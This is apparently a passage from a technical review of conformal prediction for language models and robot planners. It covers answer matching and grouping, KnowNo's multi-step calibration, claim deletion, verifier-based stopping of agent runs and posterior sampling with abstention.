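If f is one third, a judged miss rate of 6.7% corresponds to a true rate of 10%. Even if f is known exactly, estimating the true rate to a given precision takes about 1.6 times as many prompts as with a perfect judge. Estimating f takes the most work because it requires sets that contain no good answer. If 10% of sets are like this, people must check about 1,000 prompts to find 100 of them. f also changes with the thresholds, since larger sets give the judge more chances to err.

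Human or model checks should concentrate on accepted answers, because wrong acceptances are the errors that break the guarantee. Azizi's audit instead re-examined the cases that his tests had classed as non-matches, and did not validate all the positive matches. This was a reasonable way to find out whether missed paraphrases explained the low coverage. But it can only raise the match rate, so wrong acceptances by the original tests may remain in the results.

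### Grouping answers by meaning

Many methods also require a test of whether two sampled answers mean the same thing. Li and colleagues use two-way entailment, in which a classifier checks whether each sentence implies the other. "Put the sponge in the top drawer" implies "Put the sponge in a drawer", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two count as different answers. If one direction were enough, the vague sentence could match both the top-drawer and the middle-drawer instructions, linking two different actions. Noorani and colleagues instead ask Llama-3 8B whether two answers are equivalent.

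Azizi groups answers by the cosine similarity of their numerical representations. The first answer starts a group, and every later answer whose similarity to it is at least 0.7 joins. The first answer left over starts the next group, and so on. Azizi acknowledges that the result depends on the order of the answers. If the vague sentence about a drawer comes first, the top-drawer and middle-drawer sentences may both join its group, even if they would have been in separate groups in another order.

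The harm from a grouping error depends on how the method uses the groups. Li and colleagues use group size as one component of an answer's reliability score, so a wrong answer placed in a large group gets a higher score. However, the answers remain separate candidates and calibration allows for poor scores, which means coverage holds even though the sets may grow.

In CPQ, the groups determine the estimated missing mass, which is the share of samples whose meaning occurred only once. In the earlier example, ten samples had counts of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, so the estimate was 0.3. If the program treats five wordings of the most common answer as five different answers, eight answers occur once and the estimate rises to 0.8. If it wrongly merges the three rare answers into one, the counts become 5, 3 and 2, and the estimate falls to zero. Splitting therefore makes the catch-all option look more necessary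 than it is and fills the set with paraphrases, while merging makes the option look less necessary than it is.

CPQ also uses one rule to group answers and another to judge whether they are correct. A model might put "12" and "twelve" in the same group, while the exact-match rule accepts only "12". If the model wrote only "twelve", calibration would record that the correct answer was never sampled. This error is conservative, but it would make the catch-all option appear more often.

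When the prediction set consists of groups of merged answers, as in Azizi's method, a group can count as correct even if the answer shown to the user is wrong. Each group's representative is its most frequent answer, but several of his matching tests also search the group's other answers. Suppose a group contains "top drawer" six times and "middle drawer" once, and the user means the middle drawer. A test that searches the whole group finds a match, so the group counts as correct, but a user who sees only the representative reads "top drawer". The guarantee applies to what the user sees only if the developer judges the representative alone.

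### When grouping and matching fail together

Azizi tested how much his results depend on the encoder, the model that turns each text into numbers. He kept Qwen3-8B's answers and all the cut-offs fixed and changed only the encoder, which the program uses for both grouping and matching. The table shows the share of questions with a matching answer, followed by the average number of groups per set.

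| Encoder | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (the default) | 78.0% / 1.82 | 67.0% / 1.30 | 53.6% / 1.74 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 75.3% / 2.02 | 66.5% / 1.55 | 52.2% / 2.13 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 93.7% / 1.28 | 88.0% / 1.00 | 76.2% / 1.65 |
| e5-large-v2 | 100% / 1.00 | 100% / 1.00 | 100% / 1.00 |

With the last encoder, coverage was also 100% on all three datasets, and every set contained one answer. These results look perfect only because the encoder gave such high similarities that the grouping became meaningless and the reference matched whatever answer was in the set. Choosing an encoder by coverage and set size would therefore select the worst of the four.

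The match rates of the top two encoders differ by less than three percentage points, but this doesn't show that their matches are right. Both use the same lexical tests, so they could wrongly accept the same answers. A simple check is to compare each model answer with the reference answer for a different question. A sound rule should reject almost all of these pairs. The check needs no human labels and would immediately expose a rule that accepts every pair.

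### Removing duplicates without losing an action

After building a prediction set, Li and colleagues remove near-duplicates by merging answers with a similarity above 0.9. This consistently made the sets smaller. The step is safe if merged answers always get the same result from the admission function, since it then doesn't matter which one remains. If the program merges the two drawer sentences and keeps the wrong one, the set loses its only admissible answer after calibration, and the guarantee no longer covers the result.

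Conformal language modeling and SCOPE-Gen avoid this problem by removing duplicates before counting misses during calibration. The losses may still occur mainly on requests that differ from a common one by a single word.

A robot asks a needless question if its program treats two wordings of one action as different actions. If the program instead merges placing an object in the top drawer with placing it in the middle drawer, the prediction set appears to contain one action and the robot proceeds without asking. To reduce the risk of such a merge, a planner could extract the action, object and destination from each sentence and merge two sentences only when all three match. The top and middle drawers would then count as different destinations, however similar the sentences are. The extraction step can also make mistakes, so it has to be included in calibration.

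## From a set of candidates to an action

A prediction set for "place the bowl in the microwave" may contain both the plastic bowl and the metal one. The set covers the right action, but the robot still has to pick a bowl. Taking the more probable option gives up the guarantee. In the kitchen experiment, never asking for help lowered plan success from 87% to 62%.

There are three ways to get from a set to an action. A person can choose from the set, which requires someone who is present, knows the right action and answers correctly. The system can decline to act when the set has several members, if doing nothing is acceptable, as it more often is for a trivia program than for a robot holding a hot pan. Or the developer can calibrate a single output instead of a set, if the program can make a doubtful output safer, such as by deleting its least reliable claims.

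### Plans with several steps

KnowNo relies on a person, whose correct answer is enough for a single step. Over longer plans, errors accumulate. If each of ten steps has a set with 95% coverage and the misses are independent, all ten sets contain the right action with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The probability is 0.95 if the misses all fall on the same plans, and 0.50 if no plan has more than one miss. A developer who wants 75% of ten-step plans to succeed needs 97.2% coverage per step if the misses are independent, and 97.5% if they may be dependent in any way.

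The robot's actions also change its later inputs. If it picks up the wrong block, it faces a scene unlike those in the calibration data, where every earlier action was correct. Coverage at the following steps could then be far below 95%.

Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one example. A calibration example consists of a sequence of scenes and the right action in each, where every scene results from performing the right actions before it. The confidence of a sequence is that of its weakest step:

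f(sequence) = the smallest f(xₜ, yₜ) over all steps t,

where f(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability that the model gives to the letter of action yₜ in scene xₜ. The nonconformity score is one minus this value, and the threshold q comes from the usual procedure, with whole tasks in place of single steps. The steps within a task are not exchangeable, but the tasks are.

Suppose the right actions in a three-step task have probabilities of 0.70, 0.35 and 0.60. The confidence of the sequence is the lowest of these, 0.35, and its score is one minus the confidence, 0.65. If q is 0.70, the prediction set contains every sequence whose actions all have a probability of at least 0.30, including this one.

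The robot cannot build this set when it starts, because the later scenes don't exist yet. KnowNo instead builds a set at each step, with the same q, from the options whose probability is at least 1 − q. The two constructions agree, since each of these statements is equivalent to the next:

1. The sequence is in the sequence-level set.
2. The smallest f(xₜ, yₜ) is at least 1 − q.
3. f(xₜ, yₜ) is at least 1 − q at every step.
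4. Action yₜ is in the set for step t, at every step.

This works because the score is the minimum of the probabilities. If it were their average, whether an action belonged in the first set would depend on later probabilities that the robot can't yet compute.

When calibration uses whole tasks, one threshold has to accommodate the worst step of most tasks. A longer plan tends to have a lower-scoring worst step, so the threshold falls and even the easy steps get larger sets. For the same reason, a threshold calibrated on three-step tasks does not provide the same coverage on ten-step ones. But calibrating on whole tasks accounts for how misses cluster, whereas dividing α among the steps has to allow for the worst case. Ren and colleagues criticise some earlier robotics methods as too conservative because they divide α this way.

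### Why wrong actions do not break the bound

The calibration sequences contain only scenes that follow right actions, but a real robot sometimes makes mistakes. Ren and colleagues' proof applies the single-step argument at each step to show that, with the person's help, the robot can choose a wrong action only when a set lacks the right one.

In a hypothetical second run of the same task, someone tells the robot the right action at every step. This run comes from the same distribution as the calibration sequences, so with probability at least 1 − α, all its sets contain the right action. When they do, the real robot also performs the right action each time and sees the same scenes. The two runs can differ only after a set has missed the right action. The bound already counts that task as a failure, so later errors can't increase the number of failed tasks. They can make the failure more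 serious, because the robot may continue with full confidence in a scene for which its threshold was not calibrated.

When a task can be done in several orders, the acceptable sequences of actions form a tree. If the robot has to pick up three blocks in any order, for example, the acceptable actions at the second step depend on which block it took first. Calibration follows a single branch by taking the acceptable option with the highest probability at each step. The person has to follow the same branch during use, so KnowNo lists the options by probability and asks for the highest-ranked acceptable one. If the person picks a lower-ranked acceptable option instead, the proof no longer covers the remaining steps.

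### The food-sorting trials

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step method on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items. They simulated a user who likes healthy food such as eggs and fruit and dislikes doughnuts and Skittles, but the prompt included only some of these preferences. The target error rate was 25%. As in the kitchen experiment, they used simulation to find the setting at which Simple Set, the uncalibrated method, matched KnowNo's planning success. They then ran 50 trials with each method on the physical robot.

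| Method | Requested success | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| Never asks | – | 0.41 | 0.38 | – | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo's success rate came within one percentage point of the requested rate, which Ren and colleagues describe as achieving it precisely. But with 50 trials the standard error is about six points, so a match that close is partly luck. Labelling 400 multi-step examples took about four hours, more than twice as long as labelling single-step ones.

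KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps, while Simple Set asked at 87% when the researchers requested 75% success from it directly. KnowNo asked at least once in 46 of 50 trials and Simple Set in every trial, a difference that could be chance. For the user, it matters more that KnowNo interrupted nearly every trial. Even a tolerable rate of questions per step can have this effect on long tasks. If each of three steps independently has a 58% chance of prompting a question, 93% of trials include at least one.

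### Errors that the guarantee does not cover

The multi-step guarantee assumes that the prompt describes the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the person answers correctly. Ren and colleagues list all three as limitations.

If the object detector overlooks the metal bowl, the planner may return a set calibrated for a kitchen with only one bowl. Calibration could account for some of these errors if developers created the calibration prompts with the real detector and labeled the right actions by looking at the real scene. Detector errors would then lower the scores of some right actions, and the threshold would rise to compensate. This works only if the detector makes the same kinds of errors at the same rate during use.

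Failed movements caused KnowNo to fail one of its 50 food-sorting trials and a larger share of the kitchen trials. In a multi-step task, dropping an item also leaves a scene that a successful action would not have produced, so the argument about the imaginary run no longer applies.

Asking the user more questions protects against the planner's errors but gives the user more chances to answer wrongly. If KnowNo asks about 1.7 questions per trial and the user answers 5% of them wrongly, up to 8.7% of trials will contain a wrong answer. The guaranteed success rate then falls from 75% to about 66%.

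Yuan and colleagues' planner, described earlier, addresses the second assumption by offering only actions that the robot's control policy would probably produce. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) goes further by calibrating on measured performance. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A separate learned policy can reword the user's instruction, which sometimes improves the robot's performance and sometimes worsens it. A predictor uses the starting scene to estimate how much the new wording would help, and the system switches to that wording only if the estimate exceeds a conformal threshold.

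The calibration data record how much the new wording changed the robot's actual performance, so they account for failed movements. The threshold limits how often the system switches to the new wording when repeating the original instruction would have worked better, but not how often the robot fails, because the original instruction may fail too.

### Deleting claims until the rest is reliable

When nobody is available to choose from a set, the guarantee has to apply to a single output. Mohri and Hashimoto achieve this by making the output less specific. They treat a statement as the set of all statements that imply it. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" stands for a set that includes "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". The vaguer statement is true exactly when its set contains the full truth. Deleting a claim from an answer enlarges the set, and an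 empty answer stands for every possible statement. A program can therefore use an infinite prediction set for free text without listing its members.

The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes an answer, and a program splits it into claims and scores each one.
2. For each calibration answer, people mark the false claims. The program records the lowest threshold at which, there and at every higher threshold, only true claims remain.
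3. The program sorts these thresholds and takes the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
4. For a new answer, it deletes the claims that score below this threshold and merges the rest into a text.

In one of the paper's examples, the model says that Lincoln was born in Idaho and also gives his job and what he was best known for. Suppose the false birthplace scores 1 and the true claims score 4 and 5. Any threshold above 1 is safe for this answer. If the birthplace had also scored 5, only a threshold above 5 would be safe, and it would remove every claim. By the usual counting argument, a new answer's lowest safe threshold is at or below the calibrated one with probability at least 1 − α, in which case the remaining text contains no false claim.

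Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4, with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. The best practical score came from sampling five more answers and counting how many repeated the claim.

| Task | Answers without a false claim before deletion | After deletion | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
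| Biographies | about 25–30% | about 80% | about half |
| Search-engine questions | about 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | about 75–80% | about 90–95% | about a tenth |

(The ranges reflect slightly different figures in different parts of the paper.)

How much content is lost depends on how often the model errs and how well the score identifies the errors. Most of the biographies lost around half their claims, so the deletions were spread across biographies rather than concentrated in the hard ones. With only 25 calibration prompts in each random split, the measured share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across splits. Mohri and Hashimoto also considered a weaker guarantee, that a chosen fraction of the remaining claims is true, but found that it preserved little additional content.

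Step 4 also requires that merging the claims add nothing new. GPT-4 does the merging, so it could introduce a false claim after calibration.

Deleting claims works better for lists of facts than for arguments. A proof with a step removed may contain only true statements and still not establish its conclusion. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

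Plans are harder still, because deleting a step can make a safe plan dangerous, whereas a true description stays true when it loses a sentence. If the plan is "Turn off the burner, put on the oven glove, lift the pan" and the program deletes the second step because of its low score, the robot lifts a hot pan without protection. A vaguer plan also gives the robot less to execute. "Put the bowl somewhere" may fit what the user wants, but the robot still has to choose a place. The only clear counterpart to deleting sentences from a description is the empty plan, under which the robot does nothing.

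### Stopping an agent's run

Agents that use tools, such as programs that search the web or run code, write their own actions and often take many steps before they produce an answer. SAFER's abstention applies to a whole task, which is too coarse for these agents because the decision has to be about a particular run, preferably before it finishes. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model, the verifier, to score the run after every action, and a calibrated rule to stop runs that look likely to fail. The rule uses only the run that the agent produced, so it doesn't need a list of alternative actions.

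The verifier's scores come with no guarantee. Checking them after every step also gives the program more chances to stop a good run by mistake. The method therefore converts the scores so far into a measure of suspicion:

M = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π),

where π is the share of runs that succeed and g is the estimated probability that this run will succeed, given its scores so far. A simple logistic regression for each step supplies g. If π is 0.6 and g has fallen to 0.2, M is 4 × 1.5, or 6. Such scores are about six times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

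For calibration, the program uses only successful runs. It records the highest value of M in each and uses these peaks to set a threshold that, with probability 1 − δ, at most a share α of successful runs will ever exceed. With 100 successful runs, α = 0.09 and δ = 0.01, the threshold is the 98th smallest peak. With fewer than 49 successful runs at these settings, the method never stops a run. Like KnowNo's multi-step score, this method summarises a whole sequence by one number from its worst moment, so the steps may depend on each other in any way.

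Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six question-answering and mathematics datasets with two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4 as a step-by-step reasoner. The table gives results for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, when the user allows the program to stop 40% of successful runs.

| Rule | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, uncalibrated | 60% | 84% |
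| Suspicion measure, standard theoretical threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Suspicion measure, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |

The first two rules exceed the 40% allowance. E-valuator stops far more failing runs than a calibrated threshold on the verifier's score, partly because it uses more of that allowance.

Early stopping also saves computation. On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, while the verifier-based rules needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. This is a small gain over skipping 16% of the problems at random, which would save about as many tokens and keep 84% of the correct answers. The best result on any dataset was 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

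For a system that acts, the larger concern is that a failing run will continue. The default guarantee doesn't limit how often this happens, but Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can swap the roles of success and failure to limit it instead. Even then, the share of failures among the runs that pass depends on how often the agent fails. With E-valuator on HotpotQA, 69% of successful runs and 22% of failing runs pass. At those rates, failures make up 24% of the runs that pass if half of an agent's runs would fail, and 56% if 80% would fail.

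Stopping a run also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent is only answering questions, a late alarm wastes some computing time. But if it sent an email or deleted a file at step three, an alarm at step five does little good. The check would have to come before such actions take effect. Sadhuka and colleagues mention the early detection of harmful runs as a possible use, but their experiments cover only questions and mathematics.

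### Calibrating the distribution of answers

Deletion edits an answer after the model has written it. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues instead change how often the system gives each complete answer. A scoring model rates every claim between 0 and 1, on the assumption that the earlier claims are correct. The program multiplies the ratings:

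S(y) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ.

The system then samples from the model's distribution restricted to answers with S(y) ≥ τ. In Bayesian terms, the original distribution is the prior and the restricted one is the posterior. If the ratings were accurate probabilities, S(y) would be the probability that the whole answer is correct, and τ = 1 − α would be enough. A language model's ratings are not this accurate, so τ needs calibration. Ten claims rated 0.95 give a product of 0.60, as with the ten-step plan, so long answers are less likely to pass.

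For some prompts, the model may never write an answer that passes. The researchers therefore mix in an abstention, such as a statement that the system doesn't know the person in question. The abstention has probability β before the restriction and always passes. If a share z of the model's answers pass, the system abstains with probability

β / (β + (1 − β) × z).

With β = 0.1, the system abstains with probability 10% if every answer passes, 18% if half do, 53% if one in ten does, and 100% if none does. It therefore abstains mostly on prompts for which the model rarely writes a high-scoring answer.

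Calibration proceeds as follows:

1. For each of n prompts, sample M answers, score them, and mark each answer as false if it contains any false claim.
2. For every threshold τ, compute the risk H(τ), the probability that the system would give a false answer to this prompt. It is (1 − β) × w / (β + (1 − β) × z), where z is the share of the M answers that pass and w is the share that pass and are false.
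3. Replace H(τ) with H̄(τ), the highest risk at τ or any higher threshold.
4. Choose the lowest τ for which (H̄₁(τ) + … + H̄ₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α.

Step 3 is necessary because a stricter threshold can increase the risk. Suppose a prompt has four answers: a false one with a score of 0.9, correct ones with 0.8 and 0.5, and another false one with 0.3. With β = 0.1, the values are:

| Threshold τ | Answers that pass | Risk H | Adjusted risk H̄ |
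|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.3 | 2 correct, 2 false | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| above 0.3, up to 0.5 | 2 correct, 1 false | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| above 0.5, up to 0.8 | 1 correct, 1 false | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| above 0.8, up to 0.9 | 1 false | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold τ from 0.4 to 0.6 removes a correct answer, so a false one becomes more likely. The adjusted risk never rises as τ increases. In the experiments with 20 answers per prompt, the unadjusted risk was already close to non-increasing in τ, so the adjustment had little downside.

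The guarantee is that the probability of a false answer to a new prompt is at most α, averaged over calibration sets. The proof compares the chosen threshold with an ideal one, τ*, which someone could compute if they also knew the new prompt's H̄:

1. At τ*, the average H̄ over all n + 1 prompts is at most α.
2. The added 1 in the calibration rule is the largest value that the new prompt's H̄ could have, so the chosen τ is at least τ*.
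3. H̄ never rises with τ, so the new prompt's risk at the chosen τ is at most its H̄ at τ*.
4. The prompts are exchangeable, so the expected H̄ of the new prompt at τ* equals the expected average over all of them, which is at most α.

This proof applies to a system that draws M answers to the new prompt and then picks at random, with the weights above, from the abstention and the answers that pass. If the system instead keeps sampling until an answer passes, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large M.

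### Whole answers compared with edited ones

The researchers compared posterior sampling with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's deletion method on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 20 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o scored the claims. GPT-5.4 then labelled them, using the person's Wikipedia article for the biographies, so the guarantee applies to claims that GPT-5.4 labelled false. Each of ten random splits used 50 prompts for testing and the rest for calibration. Both methods met their targets at every level.

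Deletion and posterior sampling differed in usefulness. On the mathematics problems, deletion left most solutions without a correct final answer once the target reached about 60%. Posterior sampling lost fewer solutions, and the share of complete solutions among the problems it answered rose with the target. On biographies, GPT-5.4 rated the answers from posterior sampling as more complete and helpful than the edited ones when the system answered. With abstentions included, deletion scored higher because GPT-5.4 rated a heavily cut biography above no biography. The study had no human judges.

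Both methods count saying nothing as correct, as with the catch-all option. If a system with a 20% error limit abstains on 30 of 100 prompts, 20 of its 70 answers may still be false, so the answers users receive may be right only 71% of the time. On biographies, answers from posterior sampling were slightly more likely to contain a false claim than non-empty answers from deletion. This is a disadvantage for a system that acts on every answer it gives, and it doesn't show up in the overall error rate.

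Posterior sampling also needs more computation and labelling than deletion. Generation took about 30 seconds per prompt on one graphics card, or about ten hours for all 1,182 prompts. Calibrating on 632 biographies requires 12,640 labelled answers, 20 for each prompt, whereas deletion needs only one per prompt. At a minute per answer, the labelling would take one person about 210 hours. During use, the scoring model must rate every claim in every sample, so 20 answers with eight claims each require 160 ratings. Changing the scoring model takes less work, because the developer can keep the answers and labels and only compute new scores.

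A system can save work by sampling one answer at a time until one passes. Each attempt has probability β of being an abstention, which ends the sampling. With β = 0.1, the system therefore needs at most ten attempts on average and uses up a budget of 50 at most 0.5% of the time. With β = 0.01, it could use up that budget on up to 60% of the hardest prompts. This explains why coverage in the budget test described earlier fell short only for small β.

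The experiments did not involve actions. A robot could use the method for a plan it writes out in full before moving, with each step rated instead of each claim. It could not sample complete plans if later steps depend on what it sees after earlier ones. The proof also treats abstention as always correct, which is reasonable when a model declines to write a biography but not when a robot leaves a pan on a hot stove.
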